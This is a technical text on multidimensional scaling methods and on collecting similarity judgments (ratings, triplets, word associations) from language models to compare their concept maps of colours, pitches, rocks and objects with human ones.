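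The most common way to choose the number of dimensions is to look for an elbow. As *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* explains, the analyst scales the data in increasing numbers of dimensions, plots the stress values, and picks the number after which stress no longer falls by much. Noise blurs the elbow, and random data can produce something like one. *MM-MDS*, a database of similarity ratings for pictures, reports average stress values of 0.69, 0.54, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.45 in one to five dimensions. These values exceed the maximum of Kruskal's measure for a single ranking, so only their pattern matters here. Two thirds of the tables behind the averages came from simulated raters who answered at random, yet the pattern looks like an elbow at two or perhaps three dimensions.

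Plotting a second curve for shuffled data helps expose such false elbows. *If painters give you lemons, squeeze the knowledge out of them* does this in one to six dimensions for judgments of how translucent and how juicy painted citrus fruits look. But Spence points out that data with any structure have lower stress than random data in every number of dimensions, even when that number is too high. In 1974 Isaac and Poor proposed choosing the number at which the gap between the two curves is widest. This often worked in their small simulation, but it frequently gave wrong answers when Spence tried it on different simulated data.

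Kruskal also recommended asking whether the map makes sense. Maps of two sets of colour judgments, collected by Tarow Indow and colleagues, clearly do. The 21 colours in one set varied in hue and saturation, and their two-dimensional map had a stress of 7.27%. The 24 colours in the other also varied in lightness, and their three-dimensional map had a stress of 3.67%. In each case the number of dimensions matches the number of ways in which the colours differed. The second map rates clearly better on Kruskal's verbal scale, but it had an extra dimension to reduce the misfit. The first map is also better than its rating suggests, since its stress is only about a quarter of what random data yield for that many items.

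If the analyst knows how noisy the judgments are, for example because respondents answered the same questions twice, the map's stress should be about what that noise alone would produce. Much higher stress suggests that a dimension is missing, while much lower stress suggests that the map has begun to reproduce errors. Noma (1979), in *Intersession variability and stress*, found in simulations with 10, 16 and 30 points that stress rises linearly with the amount of error and that the arrangement of the points makes little difference. The analyst can therefore work out fairly easily what stress to expect from a known amount of noise.

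When the noise level is unknown, Spence and Graef's program M-SPACE can estimate it together with the number of dimensions. The program compares the stress values from several dimensions with simulated ones for every combination of true dimensionality and noise, then reports the combination that matches best. For Rothkopf's Morse signals, whose stress curve has no clear elbow, the best match was two dimensions and moderate noise. M-SPACE handles 12 to 36 items and up to four dimensions.

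Another approach, cross-validation, tests whether a map can predict judgments that weren't used to build it. The analyst leaves out some pairs, builds a map from the rest, and checks whether its distances place the omitted pairs correctly in the ranking. Extra dimensions always improve the fit to the pairs used to build the map, but they improve predictions for the omitted pairs only if they capture something real.

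The four items from Kruskal's procedure show how this can favour the simpler map. Their pairs, from most to least alike, are AB, CD, BC, AC, BD, AD. Suppose we hide AD. On a line, the other five pairs force the items into the order A, B, C, D, so A and D must be the furthest apart. In a plane, the same five pairs allow A and D to be either closer together or further apart than B and D. If the model does rank A and D as the least alike, only the line predicted this.

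In 2001 the psychologist Michael Lee proposed a formula for weighing fit against complexity, based on a standard statistical tool called the Bayesian information criterion. For a metric map of *n* items in *m* dimensions, the score is

Σ(*d* − *δ*)² / *s*² + *mn* ln[*n*(*n* − 1)/2],

where *d* is the distance between a pair on the map, *δ* is its dissimilarity and *s* is the typical size of the errors in the dissimilarities. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions with the lowest score. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second grows with the number of coordinates. With 20 items, each new dimension adds 20 coordinates and raises the second term by 20 × ln 190, or about 105. If *s* is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new dimension has to reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 1.05 to pay for itself. If *s* is 0.02, a reduction of 0.042 is enough. More precise data therefore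 justify more dimensions.

Whichever method the analyst uses, the number of items limits how many dimensions the map can have. Based on simulations, Spence recommended at least six items per dimension, or 12 for a flat map. By this rule, the eight and ten dimensions that researchers have used for rocks would need at least 48 and 60 rocks, and a 66-dimensional space of everyday objects would need about 400 objects.

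### Wrong turns and false patterns

A program that improves a map step by step can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better map exists. Suppose the dissimilarities are 1 between items A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. The items fit perfectly on a line with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3. But if metric scaling starts with A and B in the wrong order, it stops with B at 0, A at ⅓ and C at 2⅔, where the stress is 32%. To do better, A would have to move past B, but the two are already too close together, so moving A towards B at first makes the fit worse.

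The usual remedy for local minima is to run the program from many starting maps, but this may lower the stress only slightly. Mair and colleagues scaled similarity ratings of 12 countries, first from a start based on classical scaling and then from 100 random starts. The best random start lowered the stress only from 21.85% to 21.78%. According to Groenen and Borg, local minima are most common on maps with few dimensions, and a map of *n* items in the full *n* − 1 dimensions has none apart from the best solution.

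Different starting configurations can also produce quite different maps with almost the same stress. Borg and Mair have suggested comparing these maps after Procrustes alignment and choosing the one that is easiest to interpret among those with acceptable stress. This is reasonable for exploring a table of data, but risky for discovering how a language model organises a subject, because it favours the map that matches what the analyst expected.

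In the three-item example, nonmetric scaling can escape the bad start only by moving A and B to the same point. The distances are then 0 for AB and 2½ for both BC and AC. They never decrease along the ranking, so the stress is zero, but the map no longer shows that B is more like C than A is. Statisticians call such a map degenerate.

The same collapse can happen on a larger scale when items fall into groups. For example, a respondent comparing three colours and three tools might judge every pair within a group to be more alike than any pair from different groups. The program can then put all the colours at one point and all the tools at another. The six pairs within groups have a distance of zero, the nine pairs across groups have the same larger distance, and the stress is zero. The map reflects only 54 of the ranking's 105 comparisons between pairs, and it no longer shows which colours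 are most alike or which tools are most alike.

A degenerate map is easy to mistake for evidence of sharply separate categories, but the staircase in its Shepard diagram has only one or two large steps. Metric scaling avoids the problem by using the sizes of the dissimilarities. Groenen and Borg note that Guttman's method of setting targets is less prone to it than Kruskal's. Scaling the colours and the tools separately would also show whether there is any order within each group.

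Metric scaling can also produce a pattern that isn't in the data when all the dissimilarities are nearly equal. Groenen and Borg report a proof by Buja and colleagues that exactly equal dissimilarities produce evenly spaced points on a line in one dimension, concentric circles in two, and points on a sphere in three. A model that rates almost every pair 3 out of 5 could therefore yield a circular map, so it is worth checking that the ratings vary before interpreting the shape.

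A single attribute can produce a curve, too. Suppose a respondent compares the years 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950, and thinks only about the time between them, but regards large gaps as not much bigger than medium ones. The dissimilarities might be 1 for 50 years, 1.73 for 100 and 2 for 150. Metric scaling in two dimensions fits these numbers perfectly by placing the four years along a half-circle, a shape called a horseshoe. The vertical axis separates the two middle years from the two outer ones, and an analyst could mistake this for a second attribute.

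Nonmetric scaling can place the same years on a straight line with zero stress, since only the order of the three numbers matters. But a nonmetric program given two dimensions may still return the horseshoe, which also has zero stress, so the analyst should try one dimension first.

Ekman's raters found violet more like the far red than like yellow, so his colour circle isn't a horseshoe of this kind, in which the two ends are still the least alike of all the items.

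Finally, an analyst who tries enough labels on a small map, such as "size" or "danger", will usually find one that fits by chance. Suppose we compare a flat map of ten items with 20 unrelated attributes. If the attributes are independent and roughly normally distributed, half of the time at least one will correlate 0.79 or better with some direction on the map. With 100 items, the corresponding figure is only 0.26.

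It is much more convincing to name the attribute before scaling, collect separate ratings of it, and then check whether any direction on the map matches them. Analysts can also look for regions that a theory has predicted, as Guttman did, and treat the axes as mere scaffolding. Groenen and Borg report that when researchers required Rothkopf's Morse signals to lie in regions defined by their length and their mix of dots and dashes, stress rose only from 18% to 21%. This small rise supports the interpretation better than drawing the regions on a finished map would.

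### Judging a map of a language model

Many of these methods treat disagreement between repeated answers as a measure of error. People's attention wanders, so they rarely answer 91 questions exactly the same way twice. A language model may give nearly identical answers every time, especially if the program that runs it always picks the most probable token. The error then appears close to zero.

But identical answers can share the same bias. Suppose a model rates words as more alike when they are spelled alike, so that it places "bat" closer to "cat" than to "owl" every time we ask. The ratings would easily pass a permutation test, and the map might have very low stress, but it would partly reflect spelling. When *s* is tiny, Lee's formula justifies adding a dimension for almost any improvement in fit, and one of the dimensions might well represent the bias.

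Adding more items doesn't solve this problem. In Borg's simulations, the errors for different pairs were independent, which is why they cancelled out as the number of points grew. A tendency to overrate the similarity of words with similar spellings affects many pairs in the same direction, so it can remain however many items we add.

We can estimate the error better by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question, the order of the two items, or whether the scale has five points or a hundred. If we treat each version as a different respondent, the disagreement between versions gives a more realistic *s*. We can also make cross-validation a stricter test by fitting the map to some versions and predicting the answers to the others. Neither method can detect a bias that every version shares.

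Language models make judgments much easier to collect, so a map can contain far more items than the dozen or two that earlier researchers typically used. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a person to rate but not for a model. The model may not have to rate them all. Spence reports that scaling works well when the fraction of pairs with judgments exceeds six times the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. For a two-dimensional map of 1,000 items, that is 1.2%, or about 6,000 pairs. However, the simulations behind this rule used far fewer items. The rated pairs must also link all parts of the collection, because scaling gives poor results when the items form separate blocks with few comparisons between them.

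With so many items, significance tests lose most of their value. Nearly all random tables of 100 items have a stress close to 39.6%, so even a useless map with a stress of 39% would pass. Spence's advice to aim for a third to a half of the random value still works. That target changes little beyond 100 items, because the stress of random data can't exceed 44%.

Large collections are also more likely to mix items that people and models compare in different ways. Colours differ in hue and lightness, while tools differ in what they are for. No two dimensions can capture both sets of differences, so a two-dimensional map of 1,000 nouns may show little except each noun's category. We can test for this by checking whether the map stays the same when the items change. Mair and colleagues describe a procedure that leaves out one item at a time, scales the rest, and aligns the results to see how far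 the points move. With 1,000 items, a stricter test is to scale the 50 colours once on their own and once with everything else. If their arrangement changes a lot, the large map is a poor guide to how the model compares colours.

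## How are similarity judgments collected from a language model?

The most direct way to collect similarity judgments from a language model is to ask it for ratings. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of rocks and several models that accept images as well as text. Their instructions told the model to rate similarity from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar) and to reply with a single number. Each question then showed two photographs and asked, "From 1-9, how visually similar are these two rocks?"

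Any *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair of 360 rock photographs takes 64,620 questions, and doubling the number of photographs roughly quadruples the number of questions. A model can rate every pair, but there are too many for people to rate thoroughly. In the existing human ratings of these rocks, most pairs had only one or two ratings. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) needed fewer human responses because they had people describe images instead of comparing them, then estimated similarity from the descriptions. For 120 images, collecting 15 descriptions of each takes 1,800 texts, compared with 7,140 pairs to rate.

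Whole-number ratings produce many ties, though. Even if a model uses all nine ratings equally often, two pairs will get the same rating about one time in nine.

The model's token probabilities can break most of these ties. Suppose that for one pair of rocks the model gives the tokens 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for another pair 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable reply is 3 both times, but the weighted averages are 3.2 and 2.8. Sanders and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's ratings in this way over its 20 most probable replies. They had to use whole-number ratings from the other models because the software that ran them did not provide the probabilities. When probabilities are unavailable, averaging many randomly drawn replies to the same question approximates the weighted average, but takes much more computation.

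*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) compared ways of scoring texts and found that direct ratings could match choices between two texts, but only when the ratings were averaged over their probabilities.

### Choices among three items

Ratings from several people are hard to combine, because one person's 6 may be another's 4. According to *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), this is why researchers turned to triplets, which are questions about three items at a time. One kind asks which of two items is more similar to a third, called the anchor. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models such questions, for example "Which item is most similar to banjo: guitar or lawnmower?" The other kind asks for the odd one out. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object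 concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of three objects and asked, "which one in the triplet is the odd-one-out?"

An anchored answer gives one comparison, for instance that a banjo is more like a guitar than like a lawnmower. An odd-one-out answer gives two, because picking the lawnmower implies that the banjo and the guitar are more like each other than either is like the lawnmower.

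The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items. Du and colleagues used 1,854 objects, which form about 1.06 billion triplets, and sampled 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%.

Studdiford and colleagues estimated how many triplets they needed with the rule *n* × *d* × log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the number of dimensions the map will have. For their 128 items and 30 dimensions, the rule gives 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880. The theory behind the rule leaves a constant factor open, so they collected 35,000 triplets from each model to leave a margin. Du and colleagues used 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, for which the rule gives about 1.3 million triplets, well below the number they collected.

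Rating every pair of the 128 items once would have taken 8,128 questions, less than a quarter as many as the triplets took. The advantage of triplets is that the respondent doesn't need a rating scale.

### Fitting a map to triplets

With few items, triplet choices can be converted into ordinary dissimilarities. Each pair among 48 objects appears in 46 triplets, and the share of these in which the model picks the third object as the odd one out measures how similar the pair is. Nonmetric scaling can then be applied. In the sample from 1,854 objects, however, each pair appeared only about eight times on average, which is too few to rank the pairs finely. In such cases, researchers usually fit the coordinates directly to the choices.

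This requires a formula that turns a map into predicted choices. In the method that Du and colleagues used, the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ of items *i* and *j* is the sum of the products of their coordinates on each dimension. The probability that the respondent judges *i* and *j* the most alike pair among *i*, *j* and *k* is

*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)].

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The program starts from random coordinates and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A choice that contradicts the map lowers this probability without ruling the map out, so the method can handle inconsistent answers.

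The method, called SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), also forbids negative coordinates and penalises large ones, which pushes most of them to zero. Rotating the finished map would generally break these constraints, so its axes can be treated as possible attributes, unlike those of an ordinary nonmetric map.

The similarities in this formula are not distances. For anchored triplets, Studdiford and colleagues used a model based on distances, in which the probability of choosing *j* over *k* as more similar to the anchor *i* is

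*P*(*j* over *k*) = *f*(*d*ᵢₖ² − *d*ᵢⱼ²).

The function *f* rises with the difference and equals one half when the two distances are the same. A common choice is *f*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). With squared distances of 1 to *j* and 3 to *k*, the respondent then chooses *j* 88% of the time.

### Fixed lists and free association

Each question yields more similarity data when the model chooses from a longer list. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a cue word with 16 candidates and had them pick the two most related to it. A prompt might read "Choose the two words most closely related to *violin*", followed by the list. The vocabulary had 5,000 nouns, so each cue needed 313 lists to cover every other noun once. That makes 1.565 million questions per model, about an eighth of the 12.5 million needed to rate every pair separately.

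In free association, the model produces its own words instead of choosing from a list. A prompt might read, "Name five single words that you associate with *violin*." Schiekiera and colleagues repeated this task 126 times for each noun, or 630,000 times per model.

Both formats yield a table that counts how often each cue drew each answer, and two cues count as more similar the more their answers overlap. Suppose "violin" draws "music" three times and "bow" four times, while "trumpet" draws "music" three times and "brass" four times. Each cue's counts form a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine similarity is the product of the matching counts divided by the product of the lengths, or (3 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.36. Before computing the cosine, Schiekiera and colleagues gave less weight to answers that many cues draw, since "music" is less specific to "violin" than "bow" is.

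Two cues with no answer in common have a cosine of zero. This happens often in free association, where the model can answer with any word, and it may be why choices from a fixed list matched the models' hidden states better. Both formats also measure association, which differs from similarity, since a dog and a leash are closely associated but not very similar.

The table compares how much data each format requires. The row for sampled triplets applies the rule above to a map with 30 dimensions, and the last two rows follow Schiekiera and colleagues' design.

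| Format | Questions for 360 items | Questions for 1,854 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rating every pair once | 64,620 | 1.7 million |
| Every odd-one-out triplet once | 7.7 million | 1.06 billion |
| Sampled triplets | 92,000 | 604,000 |
| Two choices from lists of 16 | 8,280 | 215,000 |
| Free association, 126 times per item | 45,360 | 234,000 |

### What distorts the answers

GPT-4o used the low end of the nine-point scale more than people did, so Sanders and colleagues wrote a second version of the instructions that told the model to use the whole scale and to prefer 4 or 5 when unsure. The new ratings were more spread out but still correlated 0.92 with the first set. Nonmetric scaling produced nearly identical maps from both sets, since it uses only the order of the ratings, which doesn't change when every pair is marked down in the same way.

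This protection fails if the shift differs between pairs. If a model gave lower similarity ratings only to pairs of dark rocks, those rocks would be farther apart on the map. Whole-number ratings are also less safe, because if a model rates most pairs 1 or 2, the differences between those pairs are lost.

The order of the options can change a model's choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gave a model pairwise comparisons from political science in both orders. Swapping the options changed the model's choice in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another, whereas repeating a question word for word changed it in only 1.4%. The swaps had little effect on the final scores, which correlated at 0.98 between the two orders. But the changes in choice went in different directions in the two studies, so no fixed correction would have removed them.

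Position bias varies between models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion weights and in languages other than English, while models that reason at length before answering showed almost none. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that position also affects ratings. When models score texts against written criteria, their scores depend on the order in which the possible scores and the criteria are listed.

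Randomising the order of the options turns a position bias into noise that largely averages out, while under a fixed order the bias systematically distorts the map. With pairwise ratings, a difference between the scores for the two orders may instead reflect a real asymmetry in the judgment, so it is best to record both scores before averaging them.

Answers also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models rated words on ten attributes five times with identical prompts. The correlation between rounds ranged from 0.75 to 0.89, depending on the model. If the variation is independent from round to round, averaging five rounds raises the lower figure to about 0.94. Du and colleagues set the randomness of ChatGPT-3.5's replies almost to zero, but its answers to repeated triplets still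 varied so much that they estimated at most about 65% could be predicted correctly. We should judge a map's predictions against a limit like this rather than against 100%.

The wording of the question determines which kind of similarity the judgments are about. A cherry looks like a red marble but is closer in meaning to a banana, so "how visually similar" and "how similar in meaning" call for different answers.

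Ambiguous words cause a related problem. A crane is a bird when the other items are a heron and a stork, and a machine when they are a bulldozer and a forklift. One point on a map can't be close to both groups if the groups are far apart. Du and colleagues added a dictionary-style definition to each object's name, which settles the meaning. But two objects may then seem more alike because their definitions share words.

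Finally, some answers are unusable. Google's Gemini Pro Vision refused some of Du and colleagues' triplets because it classified the images as containing sensitive material, so the researchers substituted other images. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked the model FLAN-UL2 whether a caiman or a crocodile is more similar to a shovel, and got the answer "Dangerous". When a model made an invalid choice from a list, Schiekiera and colleagues repeated the question up to five times, and they obtained 97.5% of the answers they wanted. A few random gaps do little harm, but refusals tend to involve the same items repeatedly, which leaves little evidence for those items' positions.

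### Do different formats give the same map?

Suresh and colleagues tested this with 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. They built a three-dimensional map from each of three kinds of data: lists of features, anchored triplets and pairwise ratings. The human feature lists came from an earlier Belgian study, in which about a thousand people listed features in Dutch and four raters then judged which features applied to which concepts. Eighteen online workers in the United States answered 200 triplets each, and another ten rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

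GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, then did the same tasks. It produced 580 different features and answered yes or no to whether each concept had each feature, which took 17,400 questions. For triplets, GPT-3 was prompted to choose which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third. For ratings, it was prompted to give one number from 1 to 7.

The researchers compared the maps by their squared Procrustes correlation, roughly the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for.

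| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human maps agreed with each other even though the data came from different tasks, languages and countries, but GPT-3's maps differed depending on the format of the question. Its triplet map accounted for 69% to 82% of the variation in the three human maps, while its ratings map accounted for only 14% to 51%, so a researcher who used only one format would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they chose. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people rely on a stable core of concepts in every task, whereas a language model computes the meaning of each word from the surrounding text, so a different question may produce a different structure.

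GPT-3's features and triplets agreed with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings did, so most of its inconsistency came from its ratings. The human ratings were averages over ten people, whereas GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair only once, in whole numbers, which produces ties and noise. A better way of collecting the ratings might have closed part of the gap between GPT-3 and people.

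The choice of concepts also makes high agreement easier to reach. Suppose the split between tools and reptiles accounts for 80% of the variation in each of two maps. The maps will then have a squared correlation of roughly 0.64 (0.8²), even if the items within each group are arranged in unrelated ways. The human figures may therefore overstate how consistent people's finer distinctions are across tasks. This also makes the failure of GPT-3's ratings more striking, because a map can score well by capturing little more than the split between the groups.

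Evidence from later models is mixed and mostly indirect. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) repeats the conclusion that the structure of models' concepts varies with the task, but cites the 2023 experiment for it. Studdiford and colleagues report 99% agreement between two maps of 77 concepts, but they made both maps from the same human triplets, using different fitting methods. The result shows that the choice of fitting method matters little, but leaves open whether maps made from different questions would agree.

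*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that newer models can be more consistent across formats than people are, at least about emotions. Eight models and 72 people rated emotional situations on 17 attributes, such as how pleasant or how effortful they were. The researchers also collected direct rankings of which attributes best distinguish one emotion from another. The rank correlation between these rankings and the ratings was 0.55 for the most consistent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 0.06 for people. The experiment did not compare similarity maps, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that GPT-3 was inconsistent, but we can't safely assume that this inconsistency is a lasting trait of language models.

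### A short protocol

Suppose we want a map of 50 animals. We first decide in what respect the model should compare them, and add a definition to any name with two meanings. We then write five versions of the rating question, some listing the scale from high to low. The animals form 1,225 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders with all five versions takes 12,250 questions. Where token probabilities are available, we use them to compute an average rating for each question. We also repeat a few hundred questions word for word to measure how much the answers vary by chance. We treat refusals as missing data.

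In a second format, we can ask the model to pick the odd one out of three names, once for each of the 19,600 triplets, with the names in random order. A fixed-list task would take less compute.

For cross-validation, we fit the ratings map without a tenth of the pairs, leaving out every version and both orders of each. We can then check whether the triplet map, which uses no ratings, ranks the omitted pairs about as well as the ratings map does.

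Finally, we split the ratings in half by question version, make a map from each half, and align the two maps to see how closely they agree when only the wording differs. If the ratings and triplet maps agree about as closely as these two do, the format hardly matters. If the ratings and triplet maps agree much less, we should publish both of them, because an average might not describe the model's answers to either question.

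## What maps have been recovered from language models, and how human are they?

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people's similarity ratings of Ekman's 14 colours with those of three OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). The prompts gave each colour as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red. The models rated every pair ten times on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4's average ratings correlated 0.84 with those of Ekman's raters. The researchers then added nine intermediate colours, and multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings of all 23 produced the familiar colour wheel.

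They repeated the comparison for sounds and tastes, with uneven results.

| Domain | Items | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
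| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Pitch, loudness and colour can all be written as numbers, and a model can estimate how far apart two numbers are. A model comparing a clarinet with an oboe has no such numbers to use. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's correlation for colour fell only to 0.79 when the prompt contained colour names instead of codes, and was still 0.53 when it contained only words that people associated with each colour.

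The most striking map is of musical pitch. Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart, one with twice the frequency of the other, as especially alike. The models' similarity ratings fell as tones moved apart but jumped up again at exactly one octave. In three dimensions, GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral that makes one turn per octave, so each note lies above the same note an octave lower. Before scaling, the researchers averaged the ratings of all pairs the same interval apart, which accounts for some of the spiral's regularity, but the jump at the octave comes from the ratings themselves.

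This pattern may well come from music theory in the training text. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it correctly mentioned octaves in 10 of 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. But it did not depend on looking up standard notes in a table, since its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 after the researchers shifted every frequency slightly so that none matched a standard note.

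One weakness of the experiment is that every text prompt included three pairs with their human ratings as examples. These were about 3% of the 91 colour pairs, but about 11% of the 28 loudness pairs. Four of the six human datasets also came from published work that may have been in the models' training data.

For pitch and consonants, where the data were new, Marjieh and colleagues estimated how well two groups of raters would agree with each other. The correlations were 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, only a little above GPT-4's 0.92 and 0.57. GPT-4 could still have done better on consonants. Human averages with a reliability of 0.63 contain random error, so a model that matched the error-free averages would correlate √0.63, or about 0.79, with the measured ones.

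OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. Compared with the average of the other models, its correlation was higher by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. Pictures are little help with the last three, so Marjieh and colleagues credit better training on text for the improvement. When they showed GPT-4 the actual colours, the correlation was 0.77, lower than with hex codes, although this version had no examples and only one rating per pair. A hex code already specifies a colour, and people have written a great deal about how colours relate, so images may have had little to add.

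GPT-4 differed more from people when it had to name colours. Given 15 names to choose from for each of 330 colour samples, it chose "turquoise" for 46 samples, while people chose it for 15. A model can therefore place colours much as people do even if it puts the boundaries between named colours in different places.

### Laying one map over another

Sanders and colleagues applied nonmetric scaling to similarity ratings of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. The ratings came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and several open-weight models from 2025. The maps had eight dimensions, to match an earlier study's map of human ratings. Because an eight-dimensional map can't be recognised by eye as a colour wheel can, they used Procrustes alignment to compare the models' maps with the human one.

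The procedure first moves both maps so that their average points coincide. If *x*ᵢ is the position of item *i* on the model's map and *y*ᵢ its position on the human map, the program then looks for the rotation or reflection *A* and the scale *s* that make

Σ |*sAx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|²

as small as possible. This needs no trial and error. As Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, explain, a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition gives the answer directly.

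Suppose a person's map of four rocks has the lightest at (2, 0), the darkest at (−2, 0), the coarsest at (0, 1) and the finest at (0, −1). A model's map has the same rocks, in the same order, at (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Rotating the model's map a quarter turn clockwise lines up its axes with the person's, and enlarging it 1.5 times gives the closest fit. Each rock is then 0.5 from its position on the person's map. The squares of these distances add up to 1, and the squared distances of the person's rocks from the centre add up to 10, so the aligned map accounts for 90% of the variation in the person's.

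The remaining 10% arises because lightness counts for twice as much as grain size on the person's map, while both count equally on the model's. Sanders and colleagues wanted to detect when a person and a model use the same attributes, even if they weight them differently. They therefore also allowed each dimension to stretch separately, which would make the two maps in the example match perfectly, and then calculated a correlation for each dimension.

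| Dimension of the human map | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, ten dimensions | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Llama 4 Scout | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
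| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

ResNet-50, an older image classifier without language ability, gave no ratings, so its map comes from distances between its internal representations of the photographs. Aligning two maps produces some correlation even when they are unrelated, because the rotation is chosen to give the best fit. With 360 rocks, however, these chance correlations would typically be below 0.2.

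GPT-4o's ratings reflected the difference between reddish and greenish rocks, despite the low correlation for red–green hue in its eight-dimensional map. When the researchers scaled the same ratings in ten dimensions and rotated the result onto the eight human ones, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The eight-dimensional map had captured other differences instead. Giving a model's map the same number of dimensions as the human one can therefore make the two seem less alike than they are.

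### Predicting how people sort rocks

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict people's choices in an earlier experiment, in which they had learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten geological categories. The researchers used the generalized context model, a theory of categorisation in which a person compares a rock with remembered examples from every category. The similarity of two rocks is e^(−*cd*), where *d* is their distance on the map and *c* controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The probability of choosing a category depends on the total similarity between the rock and that category's examples. In the simplest case, with one example per category, *c* equal to 1 and distances of 1 and 2, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, so the model predicts that the person will choose the nearer category 73% of the time.

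The theory had only three adjustable numbers to account for 1,200 response rates, one for each combination of rock and category. A second version added people's ratings of five more attributes and let each dimension have its own weight.

| Source of the map | Variation explained by the map | With five more attributes and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 92.7% |
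| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

In the simpler test, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's behaviour better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that these models capture a "denoised" version of human perception.

The result may be due more to noise in the human ratings than to the models. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human data were noisy. A model's ratings have little of this noise, even when it rates each pair only once, as Llama 4 did. If this explanation is right, a human map made from enough ratings would do as well as the models' maps.

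Another possibility is that the models recognised some of the rocks. If GPT-4o identified two photographs as granite, it might rate them as more alike than they look. Its map would then contain some of the geological categories that people were learning, and would predict their answers well without matching how the rocks looked to them any more closely. In the second test, the extra attributes and weights improved the human map's predictions by 8.6 percentage points but GPT-4o's by only 3.6, so GPT-4o's map may already have contained some of that information.

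More human data could help decide between these explanations. The 120 rocks form 7,140 pairs, so ten ratings per pair would take 71,400 judgments. If a map made from those ratings predicted the sorting as well as GPT-4o's map does, noise would be a sufficient explanation.

A map that resembles the human map more closely doesn't necessarily predict human behaviour better. Qwen2.5-VL's correlations with the human dimensions averaged 0.76, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.75 in eight dimensions, but its map predicted the sorting much worse.

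### A map of 1,854 everyday objects

Du and colleagues collected choices about triplets of objects, ranging from almonds to satellites. For each of two models from 2023, they fitted a 66-dimensional map to 4.7 million choices. ChatGPT-3.5 worked from names and definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 worked from photographs. The researchers compared these maps with one made from 4.7 million human choices about photographs of the same objects.

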